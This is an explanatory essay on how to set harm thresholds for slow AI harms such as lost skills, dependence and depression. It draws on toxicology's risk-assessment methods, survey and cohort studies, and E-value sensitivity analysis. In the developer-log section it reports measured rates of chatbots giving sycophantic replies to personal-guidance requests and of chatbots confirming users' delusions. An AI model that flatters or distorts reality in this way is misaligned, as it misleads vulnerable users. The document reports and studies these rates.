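# Setting harm thresholds for AI effects that randomized trials cannot settle

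## What a harm threshold is and why trials cannot settle slow AI harms

A harm threshold, or limit, is a stated level of exposure, product behaviour or measured harm above which someone has to act. Governments have for decades set limits on chemicals in food and water, pollutants in air and radiation at work. AI companies also have thresholds, mostly for sudden and severe dangers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, restates the companies' differing cyber thresholds as an acceptable amount of expected harm, and uses that figure to judge whether a model is fit for public release. Other suspected harms of AI build up over years and are spread thinly across many people. These include weaker unaided judgment, lost skills, loneliness, and dependence, meaning reliance that a person finds hard to reduce or that impairs them. Limits for these harms are much harder to set because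 the evidence would normally come from a long randomized trial, and such trials are mostly impractical.

Homework illustrates the difficulty. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 17-year-old in Massachusetts says she has used chatbots since eighth grade. They help her order her tasks when she feels overwhelmed, and they grade her essays before she edits them. Nothing in her account suggests harm, but many students rely on chatbots more heavily. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 16% of those who use AI for homework said they struggle to start or finish it without AI. Among the daily users in that group, the figure was 28%.

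Suppose a student does her homework with a chatbot for three years, and an evaluator has to decide how much use is too much. The evaluator might limit her to an hour a day, or bar the chatbot from writing finished essays. A parent could call either rule lax and a company could call it arbitrary, and the evaluator could currently say little in its defense.

### Kinds of harm and kinds of limit

Toxicologists distinguish acute from chronic harm by how long exposure lasts. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* treats exposures lasting from a few minutes to two weeks as acute. The reference dose, its chronic limit for swallowed substances, is a daily amount likely to carry no "appreciable risk of deleterious effects during a lifetime", even for sensitive groups. The acute and chronic limits for the same substance can differ greatly because the safe dose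 depends on the length of exposure. A chatbot answer that pushes a person in crisis towards self-harm is an acute exposure, whereas three years of using a chatbot for homework is a chronic one. Checking each homework answer would probably reveal nothing wrong. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), which classifies the emotional harms of AI systems, argues for this reason that content moderation cannot cover harms that appear only after prolonged exposure.

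Harm can also be concentrated or diffuse. A teenager who loses a school year because she depends on a companion chatbot has suffered a chronic harm, but it is concentrated in one person, and a doctor could find it. Diffuse harm is spread across many people and is harder to see. Suppose using chatbots for homework lowers students' unaided writing scores by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), and the scores follow a bell curve. No teacher would notice the change in any one student. Yet the share of students more than two standard deviations below the old average would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%. Among ten million students, that is about 60,000 more in serious difficulty.

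Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why slow AI harms escape notice. First, a slow loss of confidence leaves no trace as clear as the text of a dangerous answer, which anyone can inspect. Second, causes are hard to separate. If a user grows more isolated, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Third, someone must choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline before measuring the harm. They also warn against treating every change in a user as harm. People often ask for advice in order to change, and some studies have found that companion chatbots reduce loneliness for a while.

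In the homework case, a limit could apply to the student, the product, the share of users harmed, or the whole population. It could cap the student's hours of use per week. It could restrict how often the assistant provides a finished essay before the student has written anything. It could set the share of users allowed to come to harm, say 2% of regular users unable to do homework without help. Or it could track a population outcome, such as national writing scores, and require action when they fall by a set amount.

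The choice of threshold determines who must act and what they need to know. A cap on hours is easy to understand, but it ignores how people use AI during those hours. In Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), a survey of 1,017 teenagers, 25% of those who use AI for schoolwork said they use its answers as they are, and 40% said they write their own answer first and ask for feedback. A company can test its product against a rule about the product's behaviour before release, but someone still has to show that the behaviour leads to the harm. A threshold based on a population outcome, such as writing scores, includes effects on people who never use a chatbot, but those scores can fall for many reasons.

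An ongoing harm can permanently exceed a limit on the share of users harmed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) uses the term "standing conditions" for low-severity harms that continue across large populations with no clear beginning or end. In stress tests, such harms permanently met some of the paper's criteria, so an alarm based on those criteria would never switch off. The paper recommends acting on abnormal changes in a harm's rate, severity or distribution instead of its mere presence. That makes sense for an alarm, but it would treat as normal whatever level of harm existed when counting began, so it cannot replace a judgment about what level is tolerable.

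### What randomization achieves

Take a score on an essay that students write without AI, and compare heavy chatbot users with light ones. The gap between them has two parts:

observed difference = effect of heavy use on the heavy users + difference the two groups would have shown anyway

The last term is confounding, and for homework it is probably large. Common Sense Media found that 55% of children who find maths hard to learn use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 46% of other children. Heavy users might therefore score lower even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Mental health surveys have the same problem. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students and found that those who use AI when in distress report worse well-being, but its head of research told NPR that the data cannot show which causes which.

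If a lottery decides who uses the chatbot, the confounding term is zero on average. This holds even for traits nobody thought of, which no statistical adjustment can promise. But the method assumes that one student's assignment does not affect another student's score, and that "heavy use" means the same treatment for everyone who receives it. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that AI violates both assumptions.

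### Why a multi-year trial fails

To demonstrate lasting harm, a trial would have to assign some teenagers to years of the suspected cause. This would be unethical at any budget when the endpoint (the measured outcome that stands for the harm) is as serious as depression or dependence. A milder objection is that the control group would lose, for three years, a tool that 66% of teenage users in Common Sense Media's schoolwork survey say helps them understand their work. Trials of ways to reduce harm can still be ethical. A school could randomly assign an assistant that gives hints before answers, or a programme that helps heavy users cut down. Such a trial would measure the safeguard's benefit, which may be what a school most needs to know, but not the harm of three years' use.

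Time is the next obstacle, and part of it also cannot be removed. If an effect takes three years to appear, a trial must run for at least three years to observe it. Existing short experiments do not substitute for long ones; Parikh and colleagues compare them to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. The size of a trial, by contrast, depends on money. A trial needs about 1,600 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of a tenth of a standard deviation, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter false-alarm risk of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which raises the number to about 2,700. Current studies are typically much smaller. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies of how AI access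 affects human performance, and the median study had 110 participants.

Finding people who do not use AI is another difficulty. Common Sense Media reports that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 use it, as do 92% of those aged 16 and 17. Those figures include AI summaries in search results; for chatbots alone they are 67% and 77%. Non-users are a minority and unlikely to resemble users, and a trial would need users who agree to stop.

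METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found how unwilling people can be to work without AI. In its trial, 57 software developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR concluded that its data were not a reliable measure of the tools' effect. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse, and it thinks that shorter, more intense experiments and possibly higher pay would improve compliance. Enough money may therefore persuade people to give up AI for a few weeks, but I would be surprised if any payment kept thousands of teenagers off it for three years.

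Some students in a control group would also use AI anyway. Common Sense Media reports that 59% of the teenagers in the schoolwork survey who had found an AI tool blocked at school reached it on a personal device. If the same share of a control group used AI, and used it as much as the treatment group, the measured difference would shrink to 41% of the true one. Because the sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, this trial would need about six times as many students. Paskov and colleagues list remedies, including restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end for participants who admit to cheating. These remedies are all possible, though they cost money.

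Effects that spread between people are harder to test. Classmates share answers, and a teacher who redesigns assignments because half the class uses a chatbot changes them for the other half too. The standard remedy is to randomize whole schools. This is expensive because students in the same school resemble each other, so each adds less information. With 100 students per school and a within-school correlation of 0.1, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.1, or about 11. That requires about 170 schools in each group, before any allowance for leaks between groups. A rich country could pay for such a trial. But some effects extend beyond schools, for instance when employers stop expecting applicants to write unaided. No control group exists for that effect because a country has only one national labour market.

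Lastly, the chatbot changes while the study runs. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model their team planned to use began refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Providers could solve this by guaranteeing a fixed version, but after three years the results would apply to a product that hardly anyone still used. Researchers can instead let the model change for all participants at once. This keeps the comparison fair, but it estimates the effect of whatever versions the company released over the three years. Neither design can estimate the three-year effect of today's model while that model is still current.

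### The Red Book

Chemical regulators also had to set limits without long human trials. By the early 1980s American agencies were in open dispute over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and Congress asked for a study of how they assessed risk. The result, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), is known as the Red Book. Its first chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, explains that human evidence was scarce because risks are often low, disease follows exposure after a long delay, and people are exposed to many substances at once. Animal experiments were permissible, but even the largest on record, which used 24,000 animals, could measure only the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often worried about smaller risks, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

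The committee divided risk assessment into four stages. Hazard identification determines whether the agent causes the effect, such as whether doing homework with a chatbot weakens unaided writing. Dose-response assessment relates the amount of exposure to the probability of the effect, for example by comparing two hours of use a week with ten. Exposure assessment establishes how much exposure people have and which groups have the most. Risk characterization combines these results into an estimate of how much harm is occurring or would occur, with its uncertainties. An assessment can stop early, for example if the first stage finds no adverse effect.

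Deciding what to do is a separate activity, which the committee called risk management. Regulators weigh the estimated harm against costs, technical options and politics, and make value judgments about how much risk is acceptable. The National Research Council wanted agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two activities, but it advised against moving assessment into a separate organization. The move would add no knowledge and would make assessors slower to respond to regulators' needs. The committee also recognized that assessment involves policy choices. When data run out, assessors must choose among several plausible assumptions. These choices can favour caution or leniency, and they remain a source of dispute.

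The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues for the same distinction in AI. Without it, people can tailor an assessment to the policy they want, or pass off a commercial decision as a scientific finding. The essay says that when a developer declares a model fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how far the choice of test determined that conclusion. It also reports an objection from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who thought that risk assessment made a political fight look technical and that ever finer measurement could become a permanent excuse for delay. The objection has force for slow AI harms, where better data will always be a few years away. But it is a stronger argument for setting provisional limits early than for setting them without stages.

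Chatbots differ from chemicals in two ways that matter for harm thresholds. First, a small change to a model can alter its safety, whereas benzene's properties don't change. Second, a pollutant usually doesn't benefit the person who breathes it, while a chatbot may help one student learn and hinder another. Parikh and colleagues expect that moderate use could help where extreme use harms. An overly strict limit on AI can therefore also cause harm.

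For chronic effects other than cancer, the EPA has a settled route from evidence to a number. Assessors pick the critical effect, the first adverse effect to appear as the dose rises. They find a dose at which the data show little or none of it, and divide that dose by factors that allow for gaps in knowledge. Adapted to the student and her chatbot, with invented figures, the route looks like this:

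1. Define the harm and the exposure. The endpoint might be a score on an essay written without AI, and the dose might be weekly hours in which the chatbot drafts text for her.
2. Estimate the effect from surveys that follow students over time, from natural experiments (outside events that change exposure for some students and not others) and from short trials.
3. Fit a curve that relates dose to effect, choose the smallest loss that counts as harm, and read off the dose at which it occurs. This is the starting value. Say it is eight hours a week.
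4. Divide by uncertainty factors, for example because the studies were short or left out younger children. A combined factor of four gives two hours.
5. Decide how much harm is acceptable, given what the chatbot does for students and what a restriction would cost them. This step belongs to risk management. It may turn the two hours into a different number, or into a rule about the product.
6. Revise the limit when better evidence arrives or when the model changes enough that the old evidence no longer describes it.

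## Defining the harm and measuring exposure to AI

A student who has done her homework with a chatbot for three years may write faster, plan less on paper and find it harder to start from a blank page. An evaluator first has to decide which of these changes count as harm and which feature of her chatbot use to measure as the dose.

### Adverse change and adaptation

Most tools weaken some ability, and people usually accept the loss in exchange for the tool's benefits. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, give the example of the calculator, which makes adults more productive and does little or no damage to their abilities, provided they already know the operations. That condition matters because their knowledge helps them catch mistakes. If an adult multiplies 48 by 52 on a calculator and presses an extra zero, she may get 24,960, but she will see the mistake if she remembers that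 50 times 50 is 2,500. She may have become slow at long multiplication, which matters very little. But if she had lost her sense of roughly how big the answer should be, she would not notice such mistakes and could no longer use the calculator safely.

Homework is similar. A student whose spelling gets worse because software corrects it has adapted. If she can no longer tell that a source fails to support a claim, she has lost an ability she needs to use the chatbot well. Alam (2026) argues in *PAUSE* that users find this kind of loss the hardest to detect because they have handed over their ability to evaluate. Better work can also hide the loss from other people. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants learning data science. Those with AI did better on the tasks but were worse at answering technical questions about their new skills and at recognising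 the AI's limitations.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the AI company Anthropic, proposes a more general test, under which a lost skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS is not disempowered under this test, and neither is the adult with the calculator, as long as she can still spot a wrong answer. The test works less well for a 14-year-old, whose values are still forming and who might be happy never to write another essay. It also does not account for tool failures. A sailor whose GPS fails needs to navigate by the stars, so an evaluator would also have to ask how often the tool fails and what happens when it does.

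Some philosophers would object to testing people without their tools. On the "extended mind" view of Clark and Chalmers, which Chalkidis and Søgaard include among the competing positions, a reliable tool is part of a person's cognitive system. Testing a student without her chatbot would then be like testing her eyesight without her glasses. An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by adding a second endpoint, in which the student keeps her usual tools and checks a chatbot-written essay for errors that those tools miss. If her unaided writing score falls but she catches as many errors as before, the change looks more like adaptation. If both fall, the evaluator has strong grounds to call the change harm.

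### Ambient and personal exposure

Air pollution researchers distinguish the concentration of a pollutant in shared air from the amount a person breathes in. Parikh and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI. Ambient exposure comes from algorithms that rank search results, sort emergency patients or decide insurance claims, and it reaches people who have never opened a chatbot. Personal exposure comes from using AI directly and by choice. The two can overlap, for example when someone chooses to read health advice that an algorithm put in her feed.

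A cap on the student's hours would reduce only her personal exposure. If her school marks essays with AI, she also has ambient exposure, which only a rule for the school could change. Ambient exposure also has no fixed location. One model update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live, which makes it harder to compare places the way a pollution researcher compares a dirty town with a clean one.

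Parikh and colleagues describe personal exposure along five dimensions. For the student they might look like this:

- Access: she has her own phone, a good connection and a paid subscription.
- Tools: she uses a general chatbot and a grammar checker.
- Intensity: she uses them for forty minutes most evenings, and the time is rising.
- Purpose: she wants help with essays, and occasionally advice about friends.
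- Dependency: she struggles to start an essay without the chatbot.

A classmate could match her intensity of use but differ in every other aspect of exposure. Purpose in particular varies between groups. Parikh and colleagues analyse a survey of 1,163 American adults in which 30% of Black respondents used AI for health, compared with 16% of white and 9% of Hispanic respondents. Those subgroups are small, but the example shows how little we can learn about a person's exposure from the label "AI user".

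If the suspected harm is dependence, a dose measure that includes dependence already contains the harm, and a dose-response curve would partly plot dependence against itself. An evaluator studying dependence should therefore record it only as an outcome. If the outcome is writing scores, dependence may be a step between heavy use and lost skill, in which case comparing only equally dependent students would hide that part of the effect.

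### Why hours are a poor dose

Phones already record hours of use, but someone who spends more time using AI can be less exposed to the risk of deskilling. One student might paste an assignment into a chatbot, wait a minute and submit the result, while another spends two hours arguing with the chatbot about a draft she wrote herself. Measured in time, the second student's exposure is 120 times greater, even though the first student had the chatbot do the whole task.

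For loneliness and dependence too, the same number of hours can mean different things. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) observes that similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 about their habits and whether they felt dependent. The 74 who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day and had increased their use more than the others, who typically used them several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the groups, although the paper notes that current legislation on companion chatbots focuses on long sessions. Frequent use and felt dependence were linked partly because participants counted frequent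 use as a sign of dependence.

A better dose for homework would be the share of assignments in which the chatbot wrote the first draft. Alam describes a more ambitious measure, the Offloading Score of Padmakumar and colleagues. It uses logs to reconstruct how a person would have done a task without AI, then estimates the fraction of effort she handed over. Its designers have so far validated it with 40 software developers on programming tasks. For a companion chatbot, the relevant dose may be a product feature that a trial can vary, such as the warmth of its replies. Hours remain useful when the suspected harm is lost sleep or less time with friends, because time with a chatbot displaces other activities whatever the conversation is about.

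### Instruments and cut-offs

Surveys are cheap and can include people who do not use AI, but Parikh and colleagues warn that people misjudge their digital habits. They suggest checking survey answers against data that phones collect automatically. Usage logs avoid memory errors, but a company's logs omit what its users do on rival products, and they rarely show whether a student copied an answer into her essay or used it to correct her own work.

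Tests of unaided performance measure ability directly. They need a score from before the exposure, or a good comparison group, because a single low score could come from a student who lost a skill or from one who never had it. They also take time. Alam's self-check, PAUSE, includes a very short version. The user reads a paragraph reporting a research-like claim and picks its main flaw from four options. One question is far too little to measure reasoning, but a longer test of this kind could measure the ability to check an answer.

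Dependence scales are questionnaires that score answers about need, distress and control. Several now exist for AI, and they measure different things. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, describes a 15-item attachment scale, developed in five studies with 1,259 participants, that covers emotional closeness, the replacement of human contact and moral regard for the AI. It distinguishes a strong bond from one that causes lasting distress or interferes with daily life, so a high attachment score alone would not establish harm.

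Milton and colleagues found a large gap between scores on such scales and how people describe themselves. About a quarter of their participants felt dependent on chatbots, but as a group these people scored on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the study. Milton and colleagues favour the explanation that the scales measure the wrong thing. Several items concern emotional need, such as being unable to bear losing access, whereas participants mostly described handing over schoolwork and decisions. One had "completely depended on AI" to pass a math class. But this explanation does not account for why the typical participant who felt dependent also disagreed with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots". Some people apparently consider themselves dependent without thinking they rely on chatbots too much.

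Even a good scale needs a cut-off to serve as a threshold, and that cut-off can be arbitrary, as it is in PAUSE. The tool covers four areas of life, with seven items in each. Each item scores from 0 to 4, and the average is converted to a scale from 0 to 100 with four bands: minimal (0 to 24), mild (25 to 49), moderate (50 to 74) and strong (75 to 100). A student with 13 of the 28 possible points in research and learning gets 46, a mild result. Raising one answer by one step would give her 50, a moderate result, but the boundary doesn't correspond to any change in her learning. Alam says that he chose equal bands because they are easy to read, that they have no diagnostic meaning, and that PAUSE is not a validated instrument. The danger is that a school or regulator might adopt "moderate" as a limit anyway.

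Testing a large sample of users would show how unusual a score of 50 is, but not whether it indicates harm. A cut-off at the top 5% would label one user in twenty as dependent, however many users had been harmed. To link scores to harm, researchers would have to compare them with problems that matter in their own right, such as failed attempts to cut down or errors missed in an essay, and find the score at which those problems become common.

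### Whether dependence is an addiction

Clinicians have not yet agreed on a disorder of AI dependence, which makes cut-offs for it harder to defend. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that neither the ICD nor the DSM, the main diagnostic manuals, lists AI addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" itself.

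Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a critical review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers applied strict definitions of attachment and problematic use to 12 original studies of robots and chatbots. In attachment theory, a person with a true bond wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing it despite harm. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful connections with AI, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

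That finding describes only twelve studies, which mostly measured something other than addiction, so it cannot show that addiction is absent. The reviewers say their set of studies is not exhaustive, and the records of their original search have been lost.

The evidence on the other side is also thin. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about chatbot addiction. According to *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a statement from their university, UBC, the team compared the entries with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. They found three patterns: role play and fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and constant information-seeking. Because the researchers selected entries by people who already called themselves addicted or feared they were, the sample can show what the problem feels like, but not how common it is or whether a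 clinician would agree that these people were addicted.

Withdrawal is similarly hard to interpret. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) describes users' grief and anger after the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. The paper compares these reactions to withdrawal, with the caveat that they may not be clinically diagnosable. But distress at separation is also one of the four signs of attachment, and people grieve for many things they were never addicted to.

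Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue for treating intensive chatbot use within an addiction framework, because clinical observations suggest it may destabilise vulnerable people. Chalkidis and Søgaard think neglecting such harms is the greater error. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, and none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss some papers, but it is unlikely to miss enough to change the conclusion that these harms are neglected.

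Evaluators can measure harm before psychiatrists agree on a diagnosis. The definition of addiction that Chalkidis and Søgaard use has two parts that researchers can measure separately: repeated failure to control a behaviour, and continuing it despite serious consequences. A limit could depend on how many students have tried and failed to cut down on using a companion chatbot, or have missed schoolwork because of one. This would also avoid labelling heavy users as addicted when they are doing well.

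### What developers count in their logs

AI companies can search far more conversations than any academic survey could collect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates emotional reliance. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using one model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a stronger model to rate the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic has also published figures on emotional conversations and, in 2026, on requests for personal guidance.

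| Source | What the classifier counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.03% of messages |
| Sharma and colleagues | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information (severe "reality distortion potential") | 0.076% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user adopted or acted on a distorted belief | 0.048% of conversations |
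| Anthropic, earlier study | Emotional support, advice or companionship | 2.9% of conversations |
| Willison (2026), quoting Anthropic | Sycophantic replies to requests for personal guidance | 9% of those conversations |

A small percentage of users can be a large number of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If the earlier rate of 0.15% still held, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of heightened attachment in a given week.

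But the rate itself is uncertain. OpenAI warns that for rare conditions even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, and that its estimates may change materially. If one user in 1,000 is over-attached, and a classifier catches 80% of such users but wrongly flags 0.07% of the others, the company would report a rate of 0.15%, and nearly half of the flagged users would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient for a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as agreement.

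The classifiers also depend on what users type. Sharma and colleagues rate reliance, and their example of a severe case is a user who tells the AI she cannot get through the day without it. A student who asks for one essay per conversation would never say that, and each conversation would look ordinary. Common Sense Media's homework survey did pick up such students.

Rates per conversation are also hard to turn into rates per person. Suppose the 0.076% figure applies and every user has 500 conversations a year. If the risk is the same in every conversation, about 32% of users will have at least one severe case. If instead all the cases come from users for whom one conversation in ten is severe, only 0.76% of users are affected. The company could distinguish these situations by following accounts over time, but not by sampling separate conversations.

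Much of the gap between logs and surveys also arises because surveys count people and logs count conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys in which 16% of American adults had used AI for companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. Someone who sought comfort from a chatbot once and otherwise uses it to write code counts fully in such a survey, but that one exchange is a tiny fraction of a company's conversations, and neither the survey figure nor the share of conversations measures harm.

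User ratings cannot substitute for a harm endpoint. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated exchanges with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than usual. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, ratings tended to be poor when users appeared to have acted on the AI's output. A satisfaction score collected at the end of a chat would come too early to capture that dissatisfaction.

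The newer guidance study measures the product's behaviour more than the user's condition. Anthropic took conversations from about 639,000 users in March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier for sycophancy checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and kept its position when challenged. It found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A company could use such a rate to enforce a limit on product behaviour without data on non-users, though the rate does not show how much sycophancy is harmful.

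Anthropic has since let outside research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR study their own questions using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. This reduces the company's control over the questions, but everyone in the data still uses Claude. Parikh and colleagues compare such research to studying the effects of smoking using only people who buy cigarettes. Comparing heavy users with light ones helps a little, though confounding remains. People who stop using Claude also disappear from the logs, whether they left because it harmed them or because they no longer needed it.

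Even a perfect count of over-attached users would not show how many would have been just as isolated without the chatbot. To estimate that, researchers need to measure the same outcomes in users and non-users, preferably starting before the users first used a chatbot. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. They want governments to require companies to share data, and they propose registries of AI exposure like those that track the side effects of medicines.

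## Evidence from surveys and cohort studies

Surveys of AI users and non-users can show whether a suspected harm is more common among users. Cohort studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can also show whether chatbot use or the harm came first. Most published work concerns depression and loneliness, and much less covers lost skills.

### Daily AI use and depression

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Participants reported how often they used AI and completed the PHQ-9, nine questions about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and doctors usually consider referring a patient for treatment at 10. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and type of area, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher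 than those who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The two groups together had 1.29 times the odds of scoring 10 or more. Participants had opted in to an online panel, so even after weighting, this is not quite the nationally representative survey that Parikh and colleagues wanted.

The psychologist Chris Ferguson, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, called such correlations too trivial to worry about. A one-point difference is small, about 0.16 of a standard deviation. But 25.9% of the other adults scored 10 or more, and multiplying their odds by 1.29 gives about 31% for daily users. If AI caused the whole difference, about five in every hundred daily users would be at least moderately depressed because of it. That would be a large harm, so it matters whether AI caused the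 difference.

One reason for doubt is that the estimate does not rise with the heaviest use. Both figures are uncertain by about half a point either way, so a modest further rise is possible, but the data do not show one. An evaluator could not use this study to justify capping use at once a day.

Confounding is another reason. Daily users were more often men, and 34% of them had household incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 18% of other adults. Perlis and colleagues measured those differences and could adjust for them, but they had no data on earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and many other causes of depression are hard to capture in a survey. Someone going through a divorce may become depressed and use a chatbot every evening to draft letters to a lawyer. The divorce would then produce the association even if the chatbot had no effect on mood.

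Depression could also lead people to use AI more. A depressed person may find emails exhausting and let a chatbot write them, or may turn to one for company at three in the morning. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with this explanation. Ferguson adds that depressed people tend to overestimate how much they use technology, which could create a correlation even if they used AI no more than anyone else.

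The researchers checked whether social media use explained the result, and adjusting for it changed nothing. However, they had found no correlation between social media use and AI use, so the adjustment could hardly have changed anything. The check doesn't show whether adjusting for loneliness or divorce would change the result.

The survey offers little evidence about the student and her homework. It included no minors, and the association was not significant among people aged 18 to 24, although only 214 of them used AI daily. Personal use was associated with higher depression scores, but use for school or work was not. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, instead found no relation between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms. Students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for writing help or company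 had slightly more, with a larger coefficient for writing help (0.060) than for company (0.039). Handing over essays may be bad for students, but depression also makes essays harder to write, so students with more symptoms may turn to AI for help more often.

### The E-value

Researchers cannot adjust for a confounder they did not measure, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to account for a result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed the E-value, which is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond everything already adjusted for, to explain the association away.

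The calculation starts from the most that a confounder can distort a risk ratio. If the confounder multiplies the risk of the outcome by D and is X times as common among the exposed, the largest possible distortion is

B = (D × X) / (D + X − 1)

Setting D and X both equal to E, and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR. The solution is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Treating the odds ratio of 1.29 as a risk ratio gives an E-value of 1.29 + √(1.29 × 0.29), or about 1.9. This is too high because an odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio when the outcome is common, and here more than a quarter of adults had it. For outcomes that affect 15% of people or more, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first. The square root of 1.29 is about 1.14, which gives an E-value of about 1.5. For the lower end of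 the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 1.15, the same correction gives an E-value of about 1.35.

The square root only approximates the risk ratio. Converting the odds ratio with the 25.9% figure gives a risk ratio of 1.20 and an E-value of about 1.7. Applying the formula for continuous outcomes in *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) to the 1.08-point difference in scores gives an E-value of about 1.6. All these corrected figures are low. VanderWeele and Ding calculate an E-value of 7.2 for the link between formula feeding and infant deaths from respiratory infection, which they consider reasonably strong evidence of causation. They calculate 1.8 for breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia and consider that evidence much weaker.

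A history of depression could plausibly be strong enough to produce a risk ratio of 1.20 even if AI had no effect. Suppose such a history makes present symptoms four times as likely, and 20% of adults who do not use AI daily have one. About 31% of daily users would then need to have one to produce that ratio. Nobody knows whether that many do, but it would not be surprising.

A low E-value therefore shows that a relatively weak confounder could explain the association, but not that such a confounder exists or that AI has no effect. Critics also object that the E-value only restates the risk ratio, without adding information about real confounders, and that many weak confounders together could bias the result as much as one strong one. Nor does the E-value account for the survey's other problems. Depression may drive people to chatbots or make them overstate their use, and even an E-value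 of 10 would not rule out either possibility.

### Following the same people over time

Repeated surveys can help researchers check for reverse causation. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially, for instance for regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they felt. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People whose use had increased also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

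The second result depended on the outcome measure. When Folk and Dunn replaced the single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted lower connection. An evaluator who had chosen the broader measure would have found no significant harm. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that Folk and Dunn also tracked relocations, breakups and other major life events, and found no increase in chatbot use afterwards. A breakup is therefore unlikely to explain the link, but a slower change, such as drifting apart from friends, still could. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

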